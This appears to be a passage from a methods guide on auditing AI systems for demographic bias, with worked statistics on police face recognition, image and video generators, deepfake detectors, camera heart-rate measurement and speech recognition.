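The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. A false non-match can lock someone out, as happened to the delivery rider whose employer's face check failed to recognise him. In a police search, it lets a suspect go unnoticed, while a false match can lead officers to an innocent person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months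 pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

### British police searches

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, made by Cognitec, with photos of 401 volunteers who stated their own ethnicity. The test database contained about 180,000 custody photos, divided equally between men and women from three ethnic groups.

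The first column of results shows how often the software found volunteers who were in the database. The other columns show how often it returned someone when the volunteer was not in the database.

| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women | False match, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
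| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for White volunteers. This ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if one volunteer had caused all the errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to 4.4 but widens the gap between the two rates from 5 to 39 percentage points. The gap better indicates how many people the errors affect.

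A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches in this test, but the software then missed 13 percent of Black, 9 percent of White and 2 percent of Asian volunteers. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. They reversed the decision a month later because the share of searches that produced potential matches had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. Some of the missing matches would have been false, so the drop doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost.

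The authorities have not disclosed the current threshold. The Home Office states that, at the setting police use, the software finds the correct person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the rate reached 99 percent only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

False matches put people in the custody database at risk, not the unknown person in the search photo. The people falsely matched are usually from the same demographic group as the person in the photo, so the risk also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would account for 1 percent of searches but 9 percent of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men would account for 69 percent of searches and 29 percent of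 those matches.

Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which Idemia's algorithm made no errors for any group on the same photos.

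This is a strong result for good photos, but it doesn't rule out bias in practice. The sample included only 60 Black women. If 5 percent of all Black women were prone to false matches, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives each search many more chances of a false match. Many police searches use security camera stills, which are often much worse than the volunteers' photos.

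Officers have to check every result, but inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know they needed further evidence before acting on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Wilding and Boffey write that, as of November 2025, police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of this database, though no one knows how many people police had questioned because of false matches.

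### Counting people in generated pictures

Testers examine whom an image generator depicts, because there is no correct image to compare its output with. They enter a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a judge" many times and tally who appears. The generator usually starts from random noise, so each run gives a different picture.

In 2023, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg made thousands of pictures with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Women appeared in about 3 percent of the pictures of judges, although they made up 34 percent of judges in the United States. About 70 percent of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, although about 70 percent of American fast-food workers are white. The result for judges is more convincing, because the result for fast-food workers depends on comparing skin tone in pictures with race in official statistics, and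 lighting can change the measured skin tone.

The tester also has to choose a reference population. Suppose a generator draws 200 nurses and 24 of them, or 12 percent, are men, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 17 percent. That share would match a country where 12 percent of nurses are men, but it is far from an even split. A publisher illustrating a report on today's nurses might want to match the workforce, while a school advertising nursing courses might want an even split. A global product may have no single national workforce to match.

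For some prompts, showing a diverse range of people is an error. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after it had depicted German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. Google explained that it had tuned the product to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Testers should include prompts that specify a group or a historical setting, as well as neutral ones.

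Generated people have no identity to report, so every label describes only how they look. Automatic labelling is cheap, but its errors can distort the count, especially for a rare group. Suppose 5 percent of the judges in the pictures look like women. If a classifier labels 5 percent of the men as women and 10 percent of the women as men, it will report 9.25 percent women, almost twice the true share. The tester can correct this if people have checked a sample of the labels:

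true share = (measured share − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of men that the classifier labels as women, and m is the share of women it labels as men. In the example, (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives 5 percent. The checked sample should come from the same generator, because error rates from ordinary photos may not apply to generated images.

### Look-alike letters and the text encoder

Some of the bias in generated pictures comes from how the prompt is encoded. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which a second network uses to form the picture. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), Lukas Struppek and colleagues showed how much a single character can affect the picture by replacing a Latin letter in prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion with an almost identical-looking letter from another script.

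A Latin "o" and a Korean letter that looks like a small circle are hard to tell apart on a screen, but they are different Unicode characters, so the tokenizer produces different tokens for them. When the Korean letter replaced an "o" in the prompt "A photo of an actress", the image generator tended to draw a woman who looked East Asian. Letters from other scripts also made the people, buildings and food in the images look more typical of the cultures that use those scripts. The text encoder had learned from captions paired with pictures, and captions containing Korean letters presumably often came with pictures from Korea.

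To test whether the encoder was responsible, the researchers retrained only that part of Stable Diffusion to produce nearly the same vectors for a prompt with a look-alike letter as for the ordinary prompt. The effect largely disappeared, although the network that draws the picture had not changed. Changing the embeddings clearly changed the output, unlike in many of the experiments on word embeddings and decisions. But the test used unusual letters, so it doesn't show how much the encoder contributes when an ordinary prompt for a judge produces mostly men, since the drawing network was also trained on pictures of judges.

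Both tested models date from 2022, so it is unclear whether the leading generators of 2026 still react this way. Many newer generators use different text encoders, and some services have a language model rewrite the prompt first, which would probably replace the odd letter with a normal one. A tester can check by running the prompt with each letter from the same random noise, so that only the letter differs. A third version with a rare symbol that belongs to no living script would show whether the picture changes because of the culture associated with the letter or because any strange character disrupts the prompt.

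## Testing video

A video is a series of pictures, often 25 or 30 per second, usually with sound. A tester can run any image test on a single frame, but a program that analyses video may also react to how people move, what is behind them and what they say. Video also makes it easy to collect thousands of measurements from very few people.

### Three thousand frames of ten people

Suppose a program checks whether drivers are watching the road. A tester films five people from each of two groups and takes 300 frames of each person, or 3,000 in total. The table shows how often the program is wrong.

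| | Error rate for each person | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 30% | 10% |
| Group B | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% | 20% |

All the frames of one person show the same face, often in the same light, and the program tends to repeat its mistakes. If the tester therefore treats the ten people as the cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from 12 points in favour of group B to 32 points in favour of group A, so the gap could be due to chance. Of the 252 ways to divide these ten people into two groups of five, 36 percent produce a gap at least as large. Treating the 3,000 frames as separate cases would narrow the interval to 7.5 to 12.5 points and wrongly seem to rule out chance.

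A standard formula shows how many independent frames the sample is worth:

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

N is the total number of frames and m is the number per person. ρ measures how much more alike the results are for two frames of the same person than for frames of different people in the group, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). Here ρ is about 0.18, so the 3,000 frames give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Filming each person for ten times as long would add the equivalent of less than one independent frame. The tester should therefore calculate one result per person, or use a bootstrap that resamples people and keeps each person's clips together. If everyone appears in only one clip, the tester can use the clip as the unit.

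*SAMA* (2026), which presents a method for measuring heart rate from video, contains an extreme case. In one dataset, the average error was 5.5 beats per minute for Fitzpatrick skin type III and 10.2 for the darker type IV. These figures come from 31 recordings of only two people. As the paper acknowledges, any other difference between the two people or their recordings could explain the gap.

### Lost people and missing frames

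Many programs find a person in one frame and then follow them through the rest. If the program loses someone or confuses them with a passer-by, its later results may all be wrong. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of losing a person from group A in any given second, and a 2 percent chance for group B. After a minute, it is still following about 55 percent of group A but only 30 percent of group B. A tester who scores only the frames where tracking succeeded would miss this gap, so the test has to count lost people as failures.

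A video system can also correct an error in later frames. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A car's camera records the same child in many frames. If a detector missed the child in 40 percent of frames, and each miss were independent, it would miss the child five frames in a row only about 1 percent of the time. But a child in shadow is usually still in shadow a moment later, so the real chance of repeated misses is higher. A video test should measure how long the system takes to detect each person.

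Most programs save computing time by analysing only some of the frames, which can make their results less reliable. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, used 16 frames per clip to label the people in generated videos, because the labels were much less stable with fewer. Compression discards small differences in colour, which could especially harm heart-rate measurement because the pulse changes skin colour only slightly. This change is harder to detect in dark skin because melanin absorbs more light. A tester can check for these effects by processing the same original clips at different frame rates and compression levels to see whether the gap between groups grows.

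### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test of video has to separate the effects of a person's appearance, movement, setting and speech. Two recordings of the same person differ slightly in all four, so editing a single recording usually gives better control.

| To test | Change | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Animate two portraits with the same movements and sound | Different expressions, or flicker around the face |
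| Movement | Animate one portrait with two people's movements | Lips that no longer match the words |
| Setting | Replace the background | Visible edges, or light that doesn't fit the room |
| Speech | Replace the soundtrack | Lips that no longer match the words |

Deepfake software, which makes realistic fake videos of people, can help with the first two tests. *FairTalking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made some of its fake videos with AniPortrait, which can animate a portrait using either a voice recording or another video. Both versions in a pair should be artificial, because the tested program may react to traces of the animation.

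### Glasses and a bookshelf

In 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested software from the Munich start-up Retorio that assesses job applicants' personalities from video. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, putting on glasses or adding a fake bookshelf to the background could change the assessment.

The bookshelf is easier to test than glasses because software can add it without changing the applicant's face, movements or words. Testing glasses normally requires the applicant to record the answer twice, and nobody moves and speaks exactly the same way twice. The tester therefore also needs to compare two recordings of each applicant without glasses. Suppose 20 people score an average of 6 points lower for conscientiousness with glasses, a drop of more than three standard errors. If their second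 recording without glasses scores only half a point lower than the first on average, the glasses are the likely cause.

BR's result suggests that the scores measured personality poorly. It doesn't show that the software discriminated against a group, because glasses and bookshelves are not protected attributes. Both could still act as proxies, since older people wear glasses more often and applicants in cramped or shared homes have less choice of background. Repeating the experiment with a headscarf would come closer to testing for religious discrimination.

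In an article excerpted on downes.ca, Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger replied that he didn't know the details of the test and that the company didn't intend its software to be the deciding factor in hiring. This is only a partial defence, because a low score can influence the recruiter who makes the final decision. BR has since published *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide for journalists investigating AI systems.

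### Casual Conversations

Testing with real videos requires many people whose groups are known. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) introduced Meta's Casual Conversations, a dataset of over 45,000 videos of 3,011 adults in several US states. The participants agreed to the use of their recordings and stated their age and gender. Trained annotators judged their skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale and marked videos with poor lighting.

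*Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) describes the clips as about a minute long, with participants chatting about various topics and sometimes making different facial expressions. The paper added transcripts so that researchers could also test speech recognition. Each person appears in about 15 videos, so the number of independent cases is closer to 3,000, the number of people, than to 45,000, the number of videos. In 2023, Meta released a second collection with 5,567 people from seven countries, who could also state their language and any disability.

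### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector scores how likely a video is to be fake. If it wrongly flags a real video, a bank might reject a customer's genuine identity check. If it misses a fake, the person impersonated may be harmed. Hazirbas and colleagues used their collection to test the five winners of a detection contest and found that the detectors did worse on people with darker skin. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found large differences in error rates between racial groups and noted that the training data overwhelmingly showed white people.

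Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, compared ten detectors on about 329,000 images. They divided people into six groups by gender and skin tone, then measured the largest gap between any two groups in the share of fakes caught or the share of real images wrongly flagged. This gap ranged from 10 to 21 percentage points. Their own detector, whose training penalises features that work better for some groups than for others, reduced it to 1.5 points. The study measured errors on single images, so its results don't show how often a detector would be wrong about a whole clip.

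Wu and colleagues tested whole videos. They collected 2,964 real videos and used eight programs to make 23,712 fakes, with almost equal numbers for each combination of gender, four racial groups and six age groups. Software guessed these labels from people's faces, and annotators checked them. The table shows how many fakes a detector called FTCN caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag at most 0.1 or 1 percent of real videos.

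| Person in the fake | Caught at 0.1% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 31.2% | 89.3% |
| Man | 42.8% | 89.4% |
| White | 32.5% | 86.8% |
| Asian | 33.8% | 88.7% |
| Indian | 36.7% | 90.4% |
| Black | 45.1% | 91.5% |

The gap between men and women was 11.7 points with the stricter threshold (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 19.7) and disappeared with the looser one. Wu and colleagues calculated the intervals correctly by resampling people and keeping all eight fakes of each person together. But they set both thresholds with only 291 real videos, and 0.1 percent of 291 is less than one video. The stricter threshold therefore depends on the single real video that the detector scored as most likely to be fake, and a different sample could have changed it considerably.

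Small groups also make it hard to tell whether balanced training data helps. For the TALL detector, the largest gap between eight groups fell from 22 to 11 points when the training data was balanced, but the confidence intervals (16 to 34 and 5 to 24 points) overlap. Each group had only about 36 real test videos, so one wrongly flagged video changes a group's rate by almost 3 points. When Wu and colleagues divided people into all 48 combinations of gender, race and age, groups had an average of only six real videos each, and the largest gap reached 100 points for two of the four detectors.

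A more basic problem is that the real and fake videos show different people from different collections. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters for four detectors. The AUC, which is 50 percent for guessing, was at least 98 percent when the real and fake videos showed different people, but between 42 and 55 percent when they showed the same people. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise differences between the two sets of faces more than signs of forgery. The group error rates may therefore be a poor guide to errors on the most harmful deepfakes, which imitate a real person.

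### Heart rate from a phone camera

Even if a system's accuracy is fair, it can serve people unequally by giving some of them far fewer results. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that films the user's face for eight seconds after they unlock their phone. The system estimates heart rate from changes in the skin and discards low-confidence readings. The table shows results for 101 people in daily life. The last column is calculated from the first, using the 20 valid readings the system needs to estimate a day's resting heart rate.

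| Skin tone on the Monk scale | Videos with a valid reading | Average error per person | Videos needed for 20 valid readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (lightest) | 58% | 5.0% | 35 |
| 5–7 | 45% | 5.1% | 45 |
| 8–10 (darkest) | 25% | 7.8% | 80 |

Liao and colleagues call the measurements equitable because every group's error was below 10 percent and less than 5 percentage points above that of the other groups, limits they had set in advance. Even so, the error for the darkest group was more than 1.5 times that for the lightest, and the system discarded three-quarters of the darkest group's videos. Participants recorded about 230 videos a day on average, so many of them could still get a daily result, but people who use their phones less might not.

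Here too, the result depends on the unit of analysis. The average error was 4.8 percent per video but 6.1 percent per person. An average over videos gives more weight to people with many valid readings, who are more likely to have light skin.

### Who appears in generated videos

An audit of a video generator can count who appears, as with generated pictures, but it should also record each person's role and actions. A generator might show equal numbers of men and women but have only the men give orders. Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, ran 12 short prompts ten times each on OpenAI's Sora. Every nurse and secretary was a woman and every muscular person was a man, while doctors were more evenly split. When the prompt said that a chief executive could be male or female, all ten videos still showed men.

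If all ten videos show men, the underlying share of men could be anywhere from about 69 to 100 percent. This rules out an even split but is too wide a range to measure the skew precisely.

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, made 3,660 videos and adapted the word-association test (WEAT) to them. They turned 20 frames of each video into vectors with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and averaged the vectors. Videos of European Americans were closer to pleasant videos than those of African Americans were, with an effect size of 1.13. Across 17 occupations, the videos' association with men correlated at 0.93 with men's share of the workforce in each occupation.

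Adding an instruction to avoid bias shifted the videos towards women and Black people in every occupation. This reduced the skew in many cases, but increased it for janitors and postal workers, whom Sora already associated with Black people.

CLIP has its own learned associations, so the pleasantness result may partly come from CLIP rather than the videos. A tester could check this by running the same test on real videos of people with neutral expressions. Averaging the frames hides any change during a video. Most of the prompts asked only for a face on a grey background, so the study shows little about what people do in the videos.

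### Tuning on human preferences

Cai and colleagues examined actions directly with prompts for 42 activities, such as "A person is baking cookies", that either specified the person's ethnicity or left it out. Three models that can interpret images labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in each frame. The team then tested whether tuning a generator to human preferences changes who appears in its videos. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pictures, then tune the video generator to score highly on it. The team tuned copies of the same open generator with three reward models.

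| Version | Share of men | Chance that two videos of the same activity show different ethnic groups | Same gender label in all frames | Same ethnicity label in all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 14% | 89% | 57% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% | 13% | 98% | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% | 10% | 94% | 83% |
| PickScore | 69% | 15% | 94% | 76% |

Tuning therefore increased the skew towards men with one reward model and greatly reduced it with the other two. This matched how the reward models scored pictures, since HPSv2.0 gave higher scores to pictures of men and the others gave slightly higher scores to pictures of women. To confirm the cause, Cai and colleagues trained two more reward models, one to score men higher and one to score women higher. The share of men rose to 98 percent with the first and fell to 65 percent with the second. Ethnic diversity stayed very low in every version in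 the table.

The last two columns show how often a person's apparent identity stayed the same throughout a clip. Tuning made apparent identity more stable, so any stereotype also became more consistent. Some of the changes may be labelling errors, especially for ethnicity, where the automatic labels agreed less with human judgments. Running the labelling models on real videos would show how large this error is, because a real person's ethnicity doesn't change during a five-second clip.

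## Testing audio

A recording of speech contains the speaker's words together with their pitch, accent and rhythm, which can suggest gender, age, origin or a disability. Disguising a voice is harder than leaving a name out of a written message. Testers therefore have to separate the effect of what someone says from the effect of how they sound.

### Transcribing speech or processing the sound

In many voice products, a speech recognition program transcribes the recording and a language model then works with the text. The language model never receives the sound, so it can't react to a high voice. But it receives every transcription error, and it can react to dialect in the transcript, as it does to dialect in other writing.

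Newer audio language models turn sound directly into vectors, without a transcript. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) point out that these models keep accent, emotion and other features of the voice that a transcript leaves out. This can help a model recognise sarcasm or distress, but it also lets it treat speakers differently when they say the same words.

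Some systems transcribe speech and then score the transcript, such as a program that scores interview answers from 0 to 100. A tester can find out which stage produces a gap between groups by having people correct the transcripts and then scoring them again.

| Average score for the same answers | Hearing applicants | Deaf applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript corrected by people | 73 | 72 |
| Automatic transcript | 71 | 58 |

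Transcription errors lowered the deaf applicants' scores by 14 points and the hearing applicants' scores by 2, so they account for 12 points of the 13-point gap between the groups. A model that processes sound directly has no transcript to correct, so the tester has to keep the words the same and change the voice.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of transcription quality compares the program's transcript with a reference transcript written by a person:

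word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced, D the number it left out and I the number it added. N is the number of words in the reference. Suppose someone says "the manager asked me to call the customer back", and the program writes "the manager has asked me to fall the customer". It has added "has", replaced "call" and left out "back", so the word error rate is 3 / 9, or 33 percent.

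The error rate can exceed 100 percent if a program adds many words. One model that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested had a rate of 116 percent for Indian English, because it sometimes answered the speaker's question instead of transcribing it. The rate also gives every word the same weight, so leaving out "not" counts the same as leaving out "the".

Spelling conventions can turn correct transcripts into errors. Suppose a speaker of African American English says "he workin' late 'cause they gonna need him".

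| Reference | Program's transcript | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| he working late because they going to need him | he workin late cause they gonna need him | 4 / 9 = 44% |
| he working late because they going to need him | he working late because they going to need him | 0% |
| he is working late because they are going to need him | he working late because they going to need him | 2 / 11 = 18% |

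The program recognized every word correctly in all three rows. Testers can prevent the errors in the first row by converting variants such as "gonna" and "going to" to the same spelling in both transcripts. This doesn't help in the last row, where the person who wrote the reference "corrected" the speaker's grammar. A program that wrongly added "is" and "are" would get a perfect score there. Reference transcripts should therefore come from people who know the dialect and write down what the speaker said.

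### Error rates in 2020 and now

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, is the best-known comparison. It tested programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers when people from both groups said identical short phrases, so pronunciation, and not just vocabulary or grammar, apparently contributed to the gap.

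All five companies have since replaced those programs. In some tests, recent models make far fewer errors, and their error rates differ little between accents. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues measured these word error rates for spoken questions in English.

| Accent | OmniVinci | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| Eastern European | 5.8% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
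| Indian | 8.4% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Latin American | 7.3% | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| Southern British | 9.1% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| US | 8.0% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The voices in this test were artificial copies of real speakers, and the copying may have weakened their accents. When asked to name the accent in 180 recordings, three audio models answered "US English" 171 times and were right 35 times, barely more often than by guessing. The test also did not include African American English, so it doesn't show that the gap from 2020 has closed.

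The gap is much larger for deaf speakers. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed over a deaf woman's job interview, cites a 2024 study by Robin Zhao and colleagues, which found that several speech recognition programs performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and got half the words wrong on average. At that rate, a language model would often be unable to determine what an applicant had said.

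### Adjusting for what people say

A group that talks about harder subjects or uses rarer words will have a higher error rate even if the program handles all voices equally well. Testers can solve this by having everyone read the same text, but people tend to hesitate less and use less dialect when reading aloud than in conversation.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, proposes a statistical adjustment for recordings with different content. A simplified version of its main equation is

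log [p / (1 − p)] = μ + r + θ · x

Here p is the probability that the model leaves out or replaces a word. μ is the effect of the speaker's group, r is the effect of the individual speaker, x is an embedding of what the person said, and θ contains the weights applied to x. The embedding comes from the model under test, and Liu reduces it to eight numbers so that the equation has few weights to estimate. A separate equation covers added words.

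To check the method, Liu simulated a case with no bias. Women's voices asked 200 easy and 800 hard questions, and men's voices asked 800 easy and 200 hard ones. Scores averaged 6 for easy questions and 5 for hard ones, regardless of the voice. Before the adjustment, the average score was 12 percent higher for men's voices. After it, the difference was at most 0.3 percent. This was an easy test for the method because Liu deliberately made the two kinds of question very different.

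Liu then applied the method to Qwen2-Audio's transcripts of LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. The table shows the word error rate for male speakers divided by the rate for female speakers, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Adjustment | Clean recordings, 40 speakers | Harder recordings, 33 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.94) | 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33) |
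| Speaker | 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) | 1.13 (0.88 to 1.45) |
| Speaker and meaning | 0.80 (0.62 to 1.04) | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.29) |

Without adjustment, the model appears to favour men in one set of recordings and women in the other. Liu concludes that these gaps come largely from individual speakers and sentences, not gender. This is plausible for the harder recordings, where the gap nearly disappears after adjustment. In the clean recordings, the adjusted estimate for men is still 20 percent lower, and with only 40 speakers the test can't rule out a large difference or none at all.

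Adjusting for what people say can hide part of the gap, just as adjusting for work experience can in a hiring test. If a program does badly on a dialect's vocabulary, an embedding of what people say may partly reveal the dialect, so adjusting for it can remove some of the gap caused by dialect. A tester should report the gap with and without the adjustment, since the unadjusted figure is closer to the service people receive and the adjusted one is closer to the effect of the voice.

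### Speaker verification

Some banks check a caller's identity by comparing their voice with an earlier recording. As in face recognition, the program accepts the caller if a similarity score reaches a threshold. A false acceptance lets an impostor in, and a false rejection locks out the real customer.

Developers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. Comparing this rate between groups can hide a gap, because each group may reach it at a different threshold. In the hypothetical example below, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

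| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Threshold where it occurs | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| False rejections at a shared threshold of 0.64 | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| False acceptances at a shared threshold of 0.64 | 1.1% | 6.7% |

The program looks fair by its equal error rate, but at the shared threshold it rejects customers in group A six times as often and leaves group B's accounts much easier to break into. The tester should therefore measure both errors for each group at the threshold the bank uses. The impostors in the test should include people of the same sex and accent as the customer, because such impostors are harder to reject.

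### Twelve cloned voices

Voice-cloning software makes paired tests possible by reading any text in a copy of a person's voice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues cloned the voices of a man and a woman for each of six accents. Each of the 12 voices asked 40 questions, with and without hesitations, which gave 960 recordings. Three audio models each answered every recording, giving 2,880 replies.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the replies with no information about who had asked. On a scale from 1 to 5, helpfulness did not differ significantly between accents overall. The lowest average was 3.15, for the Eastern European woman's voice, and the highest was 3.62, for the southern British woman's. When the model compared replies in pairs, those to Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192 times, not counting ties. It rated the replies equally respectful in 88 percent of comparisons.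 The less helpful replies were mostly shorter and more generic, so a test for rude or offensive language would have missed the difference.

The researchers also had 18 people choose the most and least helpful of four replies. From these choices they calculated a worth for each of the six accents, with the worths adding up to 1. The chance that people prefer the reply to one accent over the reply to another is the first accent's worth divided by the sum of both. Eastern European voices had a worth of 0.114 and US voices 0.202, so people would prefer the reply to the Eastern European voice 0.114 / 0.316 = 36 percent of the time. Replies to Chinese-accented voices also did significantly worse than replies to US ones, while Indian voices had the highest worth, at 0.249.

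The human raters distinguished more sharply between accents than the judge model did. The judge model's values on the same measure ranged only from 0.151 to 0.184, with no significant differences. An audit that used only the judge model could have reported no bias.

The test's weakness is that it uses only one person's voice for each combination of accent and gender, so the result for Eastern European women may be specific to one woman's voice or to the way the software copied it. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge this. A follow-up test would need several voices per group, just as a video test needs many people.

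The effect also depends on the model. Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best replies, produced only 4 of the 879 replies that scored 1 or 2 for helpfulness. LFM2-Audio had the largest gap between accents, but its word error rate also varied widely, from 15 percent for southern British voices to 57 percent for Eastern European ones and 116 percent for Indian ones. Some of its unhelpful replies may therefore come from misunderstood questions.

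### When a voice changes the answer

In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of gender. They collected 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, real and artificial, in which men and women of similar age and accent said the same things. They then asked eight audio models which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker.

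Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias, with a log odds ratio of 0.63 for occupations, so its odds of assigning the typically male occupation were about 1.9 times (e^0.63) as high for men's voices as for women's. If it assigned that occupation to women's voices half the time, it would assign it to men's voices 65 percent of the time. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

Models that could tell men's and women's voices apart tended to have more bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's gender correctly 99 percent of the time, while two of the three models without significant bias did no better than guessing. A model that can't detect gender can hardly discriminate by it. But seven models are too few to show that better detection causes more bias, and the better detectors were also generally larger and more capable.

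Holtermann and colleagues also replaced the voices with text that began with a man's or woman's name. Gemini's log odds ratio for occupations fell from 0.63 to 0.23, and most other models also showed less bias with text. This supports the claim that voice interfaces can increase discrimination, but the difference may arise because a voice indicates gender more clearly than a name does. Text that stated the speaker's gender would make a fairer comparison.

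Raising or lowering the pitch of a recording also changed how stereotyped the models' answers were. This is strong evidence that the models respond to the sound, because the speaker and the words stayed the same.

By contrast, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, found only small effects of gender and accent. They had artificial voices read four-option exam questions to nine models. The table shows averages across accents for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy dropped most when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

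| Language | Correct, male voice | Correct, female voice | Largest drop with reversed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 80.6% | 4.5 points |
| Chinese | 63.8% | 65.6% | 6.8 points |
| Korean | 62.3% | 63.6% | 5.0 points |

The language of the question and the order of the options mattered much more than the speaker's gender, which had no consistent effect. The two studies are compatible because an exam question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who asks it, whereas a model guessing a stranger's occupation from an everyday sentence has little to go on except the voice. Discrimination is therefore more likely when a product makes assumptions about its users, for example to recommend a career, than when it answers factual questions.

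Such assumptions may also put people off. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 34 percent said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, but 44 percent would avoid a voice system that inferred personal attributes such as gender or ethnicity. People who had never used a chatbot were far more likely than daily users to be strongly concerned.

### A test that could not fail

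Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) show in *Voice or Stereotype?* how an audio model can pass a bias test for an irrelevant reason. They studied five models that take in and produce speech. Artificial male and female voices read 90 short passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin about typically male, typically female or neutral topics. The passages never mentioned the speaker's gender.

The models first had to repeat each passage. If a man talked about nurseries, a biased model might repeat his words in a more feminine voice. None did so reliably, and the average shift was indistinguishable from zero. But three of the models can speak in only one voice, and the researchers had set the other two to a fixed voice, so the voices couldn't shift towards a stereotype however biased the models were.

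The researchers then asked the same models for the speaker's gender. The table shows how often the answer differed from the gender of the voice.

| Model | Topic fits the stereotype | Neutral topic | Topic contradicts it, English | Same, Spanish | Same, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
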